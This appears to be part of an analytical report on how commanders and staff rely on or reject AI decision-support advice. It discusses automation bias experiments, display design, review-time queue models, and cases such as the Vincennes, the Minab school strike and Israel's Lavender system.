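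c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where H is the share of true themes a person accepts, F is the share of false themes accepted, and z converts each share into standard deviations. A lower c means that the person requires less evidence. The baseline was 1.16. A recommendation lowered it by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation and cues about uncertainty lowered it by 0.34, the largest drop of any display.

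For a person whose ability score is 1, a fall from 1.16 to 0.82 means accepting 37 of 100 true themes instead of 25, but also 9 of 100 false ones instead of 5. People without AI were very cautious in this task, so asking for less evidence wasn't plainly worse, and overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the displays. Asking for less evidence would be worse for a commander if approving a bad plan did far more harm than sending back a good one. Knowing the task did not protect people from the shift.

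Lay people solving word puzzles are in a very different situation from staff in a headquarters, but Zhang and colleagues cite other work in which explanations encouraged blind trust even among experts. They also cite one study in which explanations reduced overreliance under certain conditions. The difference may depend on whether the explanation is easier to check than the plan.

### Designs meant to protect judgement

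A display can withhold its recommendation until the commander has made a provisional choice. According to Zhang and colleagues, earlier experiments found that this makes people think harder but that users dislike it. They note that most research on AI advice has used simple tasks and lay participants. Their own results give a rough idea of how much time withholding the recommendation might add. After an engine failure, pilots with only the table of facts took about 85 seconds longer than those with recommendations, but the other two scenarios showed no significant difference. A commander who decides first also needs time to compare the two answers. Recording the provisional choice shows the staff what the advice changed. Rosbach and colleagues used such a record to measure the rate at which wrong advice overturned a correct judgement, which was about 7 percent.

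*Introducing expert critiquing systems* (Hagglund, 1993) describes software that goes further by letting the user make the first proposal, then reviewing it, pointing out risks and indicating alternatives. Thunderforge's agents do something similar when they criticise a staff's plan. The sketching version in the storm experiment is a partial test of this approach, since its pilots proposed routes and the computer returned only fuel, times and altitudes. Fewer of them took the dangerous route, but they missed efficient ones that the computer would have found. Layton and colleagues published no decision times. As a compromise, they suggest that the computer offer the best route on each side of the storm and let the pilot compare them, though they warn that people may fixate on the options they are shown.

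Printing the strongest objection beside each option seems easy to do, but it may be a weak safeguard once the display recommends one of them. In the closest test, Benk and Miller added tools for exploring other interpretations to a recommendation, and people's threshold was 0.21 below the baseline, about the same as with the recommendation alone. The threshold stayed close to the baseline only when people explored the evidence without any recommendation, which took 48.5 seconds per judgement, compared with 28.9 for a plain recommendation. Exploring alternatives isn't the same as reading a sharp objection, so printed objections should be tested separately.

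Marking missing data and assumptions should help most when the mark is specific. Six of eight pilots chose Hanover despite a general warning that the AI had used only the table. A mark such as "Traffic at Hanover: not checked" might have stopped them, but nobody tested one. One pilot proposed an empty column for factors that the system leaves out. Nobody has measured how much time such marks take either, and the wet-runway example shows that a warning's colour can affect the choice more than its content.

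A display can also help people prepare before they have to decide. Pilots who saw the warning colours during normal flight worked out in advance where they would go in an emergency. After the engine failure, they decided about 99 seconds faster than pilots with the plain table, or 119 seconds faster if recommendations then appeared as well. Seeing the colours early helped less in the Hamburg scenario, because pilots had mostly prepared for an emergency that required a quick landing. Showing them in advance suits a headquarters that follows the same airfields all week.

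### Two screens for the airfield problem

A poor display can steer a commander toward one course of action (COA) even when the commander has full authority and nearly every item on the screen is accurate. Such a display might open on a map of the whole region, with a green line to the coast labelled "COA 1, recommended, confidence 94%", although the 94% is the classifier's score for a runway photograph. COA 2 and COA 3 appear underneath in grey, and both use the same coast road. A day-old fuel figure is labelled "updated 30 seconds ago". One click approves the plan, while rejecting it opens a form that asks for a reason.

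A better display starts with the commander's intent and the time by which the first aircraft's crew needs an answer. Below these are four options in a fixed order: civil airport and coast, civil airport and inland strip, inland strip only, and "inspect the coastal runway, keep circling until 14:30". Each row gives a range of tonnes delivered, the risk to aircraft, and what would make the plan fail. The coastal row shows that nobody has inspected the runway since the earthquake and that the last fuel measurement was at 13:10 yesterday. A line at the bottom lists the kinds of plan the software dropped, such as night landings without runway lights. The display hides the software's recommendation until the commander has chosen or asks to see it. Approving the list and sending it back each take one click.

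The better screen takes longer to read. If the difference were as large as in the word puzzles, a one-minute decision would take about 100 seconds, which hardly matters for aircraft with three hours of fuel. For an aircraft with fifteen minutes left, the display should list only a few airfields the aircraft can reach, with a confirmed safe one at the top, because a commander in a hurry may read only the first row.

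## When people accept bad advice and reject good advice

A commander who has time to read only the first option on a list will probably accept it, which is a mistake if the option is wrong. Rejecting a good option because a computer proposed it is also a mistake.

*Automation bias* means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, and it takes two forms. In an *error of commission*, a person acts on wrong advice. For example, a commander sends aircraft to a cracked runway because the software recommended the coastal airfield. In an *error of omission*, a person misses something because the software didn't flag it. Suppose the program has warned the fuel officer of every shortage for a month. One day its fuel record for the coast is blank, so no warning appears, and the officer doesn't think to telephone and check.

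*Algorithm aversion* means rejecting automated advice that is correct or more reliable than the alternative. It looks like the opposite of automation bias, but curing one does not necessarily worsen the other, and a good training course does not necessarily cure both. Suppose three officers each receive the same 100 recommendations, 80 of which are right.

| Officer | Wrong advice accepted (out of 20) | Right advice rejected (out of 80) | Total mistakes |
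|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Rejects half at random | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Checks the advice against the records | 4 | 8 | 12 |

The officer who rejects advice at random makes more than twice as many mistakes as the one who accepts everything. An instructor who counted only automation bias, the tendency to accept bad advice, would still think the first officer was better. General warnings about unreliable machines may lead officers to reject advice at random. To accept less bad advice and also reject less good advice, people have to get better at telling the two apart, which requires facts they can check and time to check them.

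### Nine thousand people identify aircraft

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports a survey experiment that looked for both tendencies in about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, judging by the taper of the wing and the shapes of the wingtip and tail.

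After five practice rounds with feedback, each participant did ten more with a time limit of ten or seven seconds. In the five harder rounds, one of the three features was completely hidden. After the participant answered, a teammate usually offered advice. The researchers described the teammate as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right. The participant could then keep the first answer or change it.

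People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent for those with somewhat more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. In their view, novices distrust AI, beginners trust it too much, and people with more background know where it fails.

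That is a plausible reading, but the curve measures how often advice changed people's answers, for better or worse. A fall from 25 to 16 percent could mean that knowledgeable people were better at judging the advice, or just that they listened to it less. Few people were also at the far end of the curve, since about three-quarters of participants scored below 0.31 on an index of AI background that runs from 0 to 1.

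Most participants also had good reason to want help. In practice they correctly identified an average of 2.65 aircraft out of five, when guessing would have given them 2.5. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by adopting the answer of a supposedly well-trained teammate, but an experienced battle manager would leave knowledge unused by deferring.

### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were aged 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted errors only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

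| | Cadets | Comparable civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow bad advice by either pair of figures. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including the half or so in which the advice was right and nobody could make this error. The adjusted figures cover only rounds in which the AI was wrong, which makes them roughly twice as high. They also account for differences in age, sex, practice scores, AI background and attitudes to AI. The adjusted figure of 8.3 percent, with a margin of error from about 4 to 12 percent, is therefore the better estimate of how often cadets follow bad advice.

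The two groups appear equally likely to reject good advice. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice didn't make them readier to take good advice, and that the two problems may need different remedies. Their first conclusion is plausible, but the 44 percent figure is weak evidence for it.

 

The reason is that the researchers recorded a rejection whenever a participant received correct advice and didn't change their answer. The totals suggest that this included people who had been right from the start. Each person had five easier rounds, and four of the nine versions of the advice were from AI, so 236 cadets should have produced about 524 easier rounds with AI advice. The reported total is 516, which is too close to 524 for the rounds in which cadet and AI already agreed to have been removed.

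Cadets and civilians may have differed widely in how often they rejected correct advice, even though their published percentages are nearly identical. If the advice was correct in half of the 516 rounds, the cadets "rejected" it in 229 out of 258, or 89 percent. But they had identified 77 percent of aircraft correctly in practice, and at that rate they would already have agreed with the AI in about 199 of those 258 rounds. Correct advice would then have contradicted them in about 59 rounds, and they would have kept their own answer in about 30, or roughly half. The same calculation gives a much higher rate for the civilians, who got only 52 percent right in practice. Both are rough estimates that would change a lot if people did better or worse against the clock than in practice, so they can't replace the published figures.

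It is also odd to call these rejections errors, because advice that is right half the time in a two-way choice is no more useful than a coin toss. Nobody told the participants this, but a cadet who ignored the AI throughout would have lost nothing.

The cadets did respond sensibly to what they were told about the adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when told it had been extensively tested as when told it was still in training, and cared little whether it was a human or an AI. For the comparable civilians, the testing made virtually no difference. The cadets tended to disagree that AI is on balance more accurate than people, while the civilians tended to agree.

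Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) credits the cadets' education. That may be right, but the experiment didn't compare cadets with and without the training. West Point selects its students, and 72 percent of the cadets in the study were men, compared with 43 percent of the civilians. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the cadets and before chatbots were common. In the statistical model, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

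The experiment's biggest limitation for planning staffs is that it couldn't detect errors of omission, because participants never had a chance to act on something the adviser had failed to mention. A staff reading a COA is at least as likely to be misled by what the software left out, such as the fuel that a piston aircraft burns, as by what it got wrong. The experimental task also took only seconds and had an answer visible in the picture.

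### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting aid

*Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, July 2026) comes closer to real military work. It reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, using a replica of the interface and functions of an AI decision-support system used in military targeting. Participants judged proposed strikes based on intelligence from either the software or human intelligence officers.

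*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross that found no evidence of automation bias. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the intelligence came from people than when it came from AI. The gap was widest when the strike was likely to cause a lot of civilian harm, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information. Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

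The result is good evidence that soldiers don't automatically defer to machines, but it doesn't show that they trusted the machine too little. Suppose that 40 of 100 proposed strikes deserve approval, and that officers approve 70 when people supply the intelligence and 60 when software does. The officers trust the software less than their colleagues, yet at least 20 of the strikes they approve using its intelligence are wrong. Caution about machine advice is an error only when the advice should have been accepted, and hesitating over a strike that may kill many civilians is often what the law calls for and the commander wants.

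The gap may also have closed for more than one reason. According to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features led to more thoughtful evaluation of the software's recommendations. But extra detail could also make a weak recommendation persuasive. Explanations had that effect on Benk and Miller's participants, who began to accept weaker evidence. Researchers could test this by showing the same detail with sound and unsound recommendations and checking whether approval rises for both.

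In research from the National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately with AI agents that explained more, yet people who rated themselves as experts still engaged only reluctantly with the more sophisticated algorithms. How much officers like an aid is therefore a poor measure of how well they decide with it.

It is harder to say whether the Israeli result carries over to war. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security wondered if participants behaved differently because they knew researchers were watching, and they may well have. Personnel who have read press criticism of military AI have a reason to look careful in a survey, and they can take as long as they want over a hypothetical strike. In a headquarters, the same officer may be on the fortieth case of a night shift, under a superior who wants more targets, using software that seemed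 to work all week. Anger at the enemy might also matter. On the other hand, real deaths and the prospect of an inquiry could make officers more cautious than a questionnaire does. The experiment shows how military personnel treat machine advice when it is new to them, before they have formed habits.

### What the Vincennes crew overrode

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues use the case to show that aversion can be as deadly as automation bias. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification.

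According to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), Aegis wasn't designed to identify types of aircraft and left that judgement to people. It tracked the airliner accurately. The ship's recordings show a steady climb and a type of transponder code that civilian aircraft use, though military aircraft can send it too.

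The crew's mistake began when a separate indicator briefly showed a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator had selected the airliner on his display, but the indicator was still receiving signals from the area near the airport, which military aircraft also used. The code probably came from one of them on the ground. The operator announced an F-14, and most of the team stopped considering other possibilities, although one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight.

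The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. One of its guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard that equipment fell over in the control room. In the last half-minute or so before the captain decided to fire, a petty officer reported that the aircraft was descending towards the ship, but at a range of 12 nautical miles the system showed it above 12,000 feet and climbing. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new information to fit what he already believes. The investigators also thought the petty officer might have misread his display, or called out ranges that others heard as altitudes.

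The captain's air-defence adviser passed on the false report without looking at his own console, which showed the correct altitude. He testified that he had "reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. The captain's large screens couldn't show altitude in real time, so checking it meant turning to another display during a gunfight.

Senior officers disagreed about how much the false report mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought it might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the captain would probably have fired anyway at an unidentified aircraft that kept approaching and ignored warnings. The captain had under four minutes to decide after first hearing of the threat.

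The crew accepted one stray reading too readily, then trusted a shouting colleague over a screen they didn't consult. Algorithm aversion is a poor label for this, because nobody weighed the system's data and found it untrustworthy. The Patriot crew in 2003 erred by believing their system's classification, and an investigator who knew only that case might have recommended trusting human reports more.

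### Why a reliable aid makes errors harder to catch

Other research supports Rovira and her colleagues' finding that wrong advice does more harm when it comes from a more reliable aid. Lyell and Coiera's review, which Kahn and colleagues quote, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

Officers can accept bad advice and reject good advice without being lazy. Suppose an officer spots 80 percent of wrong recommendations, mistakenly rejects 5 percent of good ones, and reviews 1,000 recommendations from each of two aids.

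| | Aid right 90% of the time | Aid right 99% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong ones the officer rejects | 80 | 8 |
| Good ones the officer rejects | 45 | about 50 |
| Share of rejections that were justified | 64% | 14% |

The officer is equally skilled in both columns. But with the better aid, six out of seven doubts are mistaken, and anyone who learns the outcomes will start to ignore their doubts. Checking also starts to seem wasteful. If each check takes five minutes and every recommendation is checked, the officer spends about an hour checking for each error caught with the weaker aid and more than ten hours with the better one.

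The better aid is still the one to buy, because only 10 errors get through with it even if the officer stops checking, while 20 get past an alert officer with the weaker one. The danger is that errors may come in clusters. An earthquake can crack every runway in a region on the same day, and an enemy who has found a decoy that works will use it repeatedly. An aid that has been right 99 percent of the time over a year may then be wrong ten times in an afternoon, after the staff have learned not to question it.

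Omission errors are worse in this respect because an officer can check a warning by opening the records behind it, but if no warning comes, the officer has to think of the coastal fuel unprompted.

### Rubber stamps and sceptics

Legal scholars and ethicists have often predicted that human approval of machine advice will become a rubber stamp. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, dispute the common claim that these systems only assist human decisions and don't influence them. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Shereshevsky replies that people have repeated the rubber-stamp claim until it sounds like established fact, mostly without evidence from military targeting, and that they overlook research in which people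 avoid relying on machines when the stakes are high.

He is right about the missing evidence, and the two military experiments count against the simplest version of the claim, but not against some of the others. Participants in both were told which advice came from AI. An officer looking at a common operating picture may not know that software matched two reports or labelled a runway, and so can't be averse to its contribution. A commander might scrutinise the software's recommendation and still choose from the options it offers, using its map. Organisations can also cause rubber-stamping even when the individual has no bias. Kahn and colleagues note that standing procedures might require personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, and an officer who complies is following orders. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the best-known press reports from Gaza, which describe targets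 being approved within seconds.

Too much scepticism also causes problems. Modern War Institute's *Trust but Verify* points out that when users don't trust a system, approvals can take longer, and the force may lose the advantage it bought the system to gain.

The dispute is harder to settle for COAs, because an aircraft is either friendly or hostile, while the best plan depends on the commander's priorities. A commander who rejects the software's first choice might be showing aversion, or might prefer to lose fewer aircraft. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a plan that is worse than another in every respect. If one COA delivers less medicine than another, puts more aircraft at risk and burns more fuel, approving it is a mistake whatever the commander's priorities.

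They could then give crews both sound plans and inferior plans of this kind, randomly labeling each as the work of the staff or of the software. The percentages below are invented approval rates for four kinds of commander.

| | Sound plan, from staff | Sound plan, from software | Inferior plan, from staff | Inferior plan, from software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defers to software | 80% | 95% | 30% | 85% |
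| Averse to software | 80% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| Defers to anyone | 95% | 95% | 85% | 85% |
| Judges the plan | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |

In a study that offered only sound plans, commanders who defer to anyone would look the same as commanders who judge each plan for themselves, because both would approve nearly every plan, whatever source was on the label. But the adviser on the *Vincennes* behaved much like the first group, and software would not cause or fix that kind of deference.

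Another test would give the same commander the same problem twice, some weeks apart, with a choice between two sound plans that sacrifice different things. The software would recommend one plan the first time and the other plan the second time. A commander who switches plans to match the recommendation is deciding by the recommendation, while one who picks the safer plan both times is deciding by their own priorities. The plans would have to differ enough to matter, because following a recommendation between two nearly equal plans is harmless.

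Either test should run for weeks, with inferior plans appearing rarely and some of them late. If the rubber-stamp prediction is right, approval of those plans should rise as the software builds a good record, even among officers who began as sceptics. If aversion is the more lasting habit, officers should keep rejecting sound plans labelled as the software's, even after months of good results. The test should also include cases where the software omits something, such as a closed road that appears in the documents but in none of its plans, and measure how many commanders ask about it.

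## Speed, volume and the time left for checking

An officer who might think to ask about a closed road still needs time to do so. The time each case gets depends on how many cases arrive, how long a proper check takes and how many people share the work.

### Checking as a queue

Let λ be the rate at which cases arrive, s the time one person needs to review a case, and k the number of reviewers. The load on the team is

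λs / k

When the load is above 1, cases arrive faster than the team can review them, and the backlog grows until arrivals slow down, more reviewers join or the reviews get shorter. A load just below 1 also causes backlogs, because cases arrive unevenly. Ten may come in at once, and a team with little spare time takes a long time to catch up.

Suppose software proposes 1,000 items in 24 hours, or one every 86.4 seconds, and a proper review takes ten minutes. Then λs is 600 / 86.4, or 6.9, so at least seven people must be reviewing at all times. The table assumes that items arrive at random, review times vary, and the pace continues.

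| Reviewers at work | Load | Average wait before a review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.16 | Keeps growing, with about 136 items left over after the first day |
| 7 | 0.99 | Nearly 3 hours |
| 8 | 0.87 | 6 minutes |
| 10 | 0.69 | 42 seconds |

The wait would settle at three hours only if the pace lasted for weeks, because the queue can't fully build up in one day. Even so, the eighth reviewer makes a large difference to the wait. Keeping eight reviewers on duty around the clock takes 24 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for illness.

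When a headquarters has a deadline, reviewers may avoid a backlog by shortening each review. To keep up with arrivals, they can spend at most k/λ on each item, which is 4 minutes and 19 seconds with three reviewers and 86 seconds with one. Suppose a proper review consists of five two-minute checks: when somebody last observed the site, whether other records disagree, what a recent image shows, who lives nearby, and whether it would be better to wait. Three reviewers have time for only two of these checks per item. They still sign 1,000 forms, so a commander who counts signatures will not notice that the reviews are incomplete.

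Sorting the items by difficulty helps a lot. If 900 of the 1,000 are simple enough to check in one minute each, three reviewers have 34 minutes for each of the remaining 100. But a site mislabeled in an old record can look like one of the simple items.

The example is only an illustration, because armed forces may prepare strike lists long before a war. A target that the staff studied in January and struck in February needs only a last check on the day of the strike. But prepared lists go out of date. Suppose a headquarters keeps 6,000 sites on file and wants an analyst to spend an hour on each one every year. That would take about four full-time analysts. With two, the average site waits two years between reviews, and if they concentrate on the sites their superiors care about, the rest wait much longer.

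### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, American forces used the Maven Smart System (MSS) to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what they could have managed before the system existed. Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan of the US Air Force, in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026), puts the total at more than 13,000 targets within 38 days, an average of about one every four minutes.

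Those figures cover only the targets struck, not how many MSS proposed, how many the staff rejected or how long anyone spent on each. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026), which relays Washington Post reporting, says that officials had been developing potential targets in Iran for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. Some of the intelligence on each target was years old. Reviewers may therefore have had both old targets and many recent additions to check.

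Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, says in an interview for *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that the windows in which operators check the intelligence behind a strike are "exceedingly small". He expects mistakes as a result, but gives no measurements. Witnesses made a similar argument at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). They said human approval may not be enough to keep people in control, because AI plays a larger part in identifying and recommending targets and leaves less time to intervene.

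The time pressure could increase. In Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, as quoted by CSIS, an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency said that large language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. The 18th Airborne Corps officials hoped to process 5,000 targets a day. Giving each target ten minutes of review would require 35 people reviewing at all times. With seven, each target would get two minutes.

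AI can speed up some tasks without reducing the time people have for judgement. According to The Washington Institute, the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time it takes to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A pilot flying toward a missile battery gains nothing from a longer wait. But a building on a prepared target list will usually still be there after another hour of checking, although the people and equipment inside may have left.

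### The school in Minab

Strikes on the first day hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor gives a death toll of 156, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died. Livingstone (2026) reports in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that the school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC). Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that the building was inside the military compound until a wall separated them some time between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had its own website.

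The evidence that an American missile hit the school is strong, although the US government has not formally accepted responsibility. OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) cites a US official as saying that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault. Admiral Cooper, the head of US Central Command, told a House committee in May that the attack "correlated" with an American strike, according to *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026). President Trump said in June that nobody had done it on purpose.

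The reasons are much less certain. What the public knows comes mostly from unnamed officials, often through one outlet summarising another. In the first weeks, these officials mainly blamed old intelligence. Investigators had looked at whether AI or other data software caused the mistake, and officials thought it unlikely, according to the Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency, so a record of a naval site might go years without being reviewed.

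An official later told CNN, in a report carried by KEYT, that the failures went back years and involved several layers. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 and wrote a note, but nobody saw it, partly because the military's systems didn't exchange data.

In October, Bloomberg published the report that connects MSS most directly to the strike, based on accounts from people involved in the internal review. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises its findings. Military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility, and MSS then included it among the sites it recommended for attack. Some Central Command staff trusted the recommendations too much, and work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm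 did not assess the site before the strike, and Bloomberg linked this to staff cuts and decisions about the specialists' role. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

Palantir denies that MSS caused the deaths. It says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. If the label was wrong before MSS read it, the error didn't originate in the software, which would fit both the early statements by officials and Palantir's denial. MSS could still have carried the error from an old file into a list of recommendations, where a hurried officer was more likely to act on it. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the software should do with an old record. A program that repeats a label exactly is working correctly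 in one sense, but MSS is meant to bring scattered records together, and on these accounts it didn't include the record that mattered most.

The reports support five possible failures, and any combination of them could be true.

| Possible failure | What officials have reportedly said | Evidence that would help settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody corrected the record | It still listed an IRGC facility | The record's history of changes |
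| A warning never reached the planners | A 2019 note went unseen | Which system held the note, and who could open it |
| Staff trusted MSS too much | Some relied on its recommendations | Whether anyone opened the underlying images before approving |
| Staff had too little time | List work fell from hours to minutes | The time spent on this site and on similar ones |
| Nobody assessed the harm to civilians | The specialists did not review the site | Who decided which sites they would see |

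Lack of time on 28 February can't explain the whole disaster, since the military had about seven years to act on the analyst's note. A last check might still have caught the mistake, because the school could be found online and the wall had been visible from space for a decade. But such evidence is much harder to notice when checking hundreds of sites than when checking one.

The same thing could have happened without AI. When NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, databases that should have exposed the error still placed the embassy at its former address. CSET lists the bombing among the mistakes that armed forces made despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. A staff working by hand from the IRGC label might have struck the school too, so the use of MSS that day is weak evidence that the strike happened because of it. In *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to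 Human Judgment?*, Marijan criticises AI-assisted targeting but accepts that outdated intelligence was the more likely cause. She also cites a 2024 American airstrike in Iraq that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. An investigation by The Independent and Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike with officially acknowledged AI-assisted targeting. That acknowledgement establishes that AI played a part in the strike, but not that it made the error.

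The Pentagon's findings might answer some of these questions, but it had not published them by 26 November 2026. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost at once that a missile had hit the school site. Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, and in May its commander said the full investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the results until after the midterm elections, which took place on 3 November.

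The only official findings so far come from a UN fact-finding mission, which reported in September. It counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States carried out the strike and committed a war crime. Lotz quotes its conclusion that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" that the school was a military objective. According to *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026), an article for the anti-war site Antiwar.com, the mission also rejected the idea that a missile meant for the neighbouring base hit the school by accident.

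The finding about verification fits a mistake in which a missile hits the intended building but kills people because the crew was wrong about what the building was. Accounts of the report differ on the exact crime. Anzalone quotes a charge of launching an indiscriminate attack, while EconoTimes quotes one of attacking a civilian object. American officials didn't answer the mission's requests for information, so the mission couldn't compare its conclusions with the targeting records. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is also a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

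### Gospel, Lavender and twenty seconds

The best-known claim about how little time a reviewer may spend comes from Gaza, where Israel has used two targeting systems that journalists have described in detail. Gospel proposes buildings and other sites, and Lavender lists people it links to armed groups.

*‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said the Lavender system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man, and checked dozens a day. According to the officers, the army approved wide use of the list after a check of several hundred names found it about 90 percent accurate.

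If the 90 percent figure held for the entire list, 3,700 of the 37,000 names were wrong. Checking that the target was a man would catch few of those errors, because a policeman, a militant's brother and a stranger with the same name would all pass.

The queue model makes it doubtful that volume alone forced the officer to hurry. Sixty names at 20 seconds each take 20 minutes. Checking all 37,000 names for ten minutes each would have taken about 6,200 hours, which thirty officers working eight-hour days could finish in 26 days. That is slow for an army at war but feasible for a large intelligence service. If the account is accurate, commanders had decided that a longer check wasn't worth the delay.

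The Israeli military rejected the account. It said it doesn't use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal requirements. Kahn and colleagues also doubt the first reports.

Both sides could be partly right. A military can require an independent examination that some officers skip, and practice may have varied between units and months. The 20 seconds also covered only one step of the decision, since the same officer said that permission to bomb still depended on an estimate of harm to civilians. The public evidence consists of anonymous interviews and official statements. Logs of how long officers kept each file open and how often they rejected a name would be far better evidence.

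### When every strike is lawful

One objection to faster targeting would remain even if every target were checked perfectly. Shereshevsky developed it with Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, and considers it more serious than the danger of rubber-stamping.

The argument starts from the law of war, which forbids attacks on civilians, and on military targets when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The law doesn't require anyone to attack a lawful target. Armed forces have always left many lawful targets alone, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they lacked the staff to find and strike them all. That shortage kept destruction well below the legal limit without anyone having to choose restraint. Software removes much of the shortage, so destruction can rise toward the limit.

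Shereshevsky compares a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year with an AI system that generates 50 a day, or 18,250 a year. Suppose every strike is expected to kill one civilian, and the military advantage is large enough to make each strike lawful. The slower process would lead to 100 civilian deaths a year and the faster one to 18,250. A lawyer who reviewed each strike separately would object to none of them in either case.

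A longer target list doesn't have to lead to more strikes. Suppose a commander must destroy five fuel depots to stop an advance. The staff knows of five, two of them next to apartment blocks. Software finds twelve, eight of them far from any home. The commander can now stop the advance without endangering the apartments, so the longer list can save lives. But if the order is to destroy every depot the force can find, the same list leads to strikes on all twelve. The effect of a longer list on harm depends on whether the operation's purpose or the force's capacity sets the number of strikes.

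Real wars provide some evidence on each side. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that Israel used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that a new system had produced 100 in a day, half of which the military attacked. Attacking only half is still selective, but 50 attacks in a day equals the number of targets the old process produced in a year. In Iran, Admiral Cooper had told the Pentagon and the White House by July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, according to sources for an Axios report cited by O'Connor. A force that has struck nearly everything on its list has come close to the situation that Shereshevsky and Shany fear, unless the list itself was selective.

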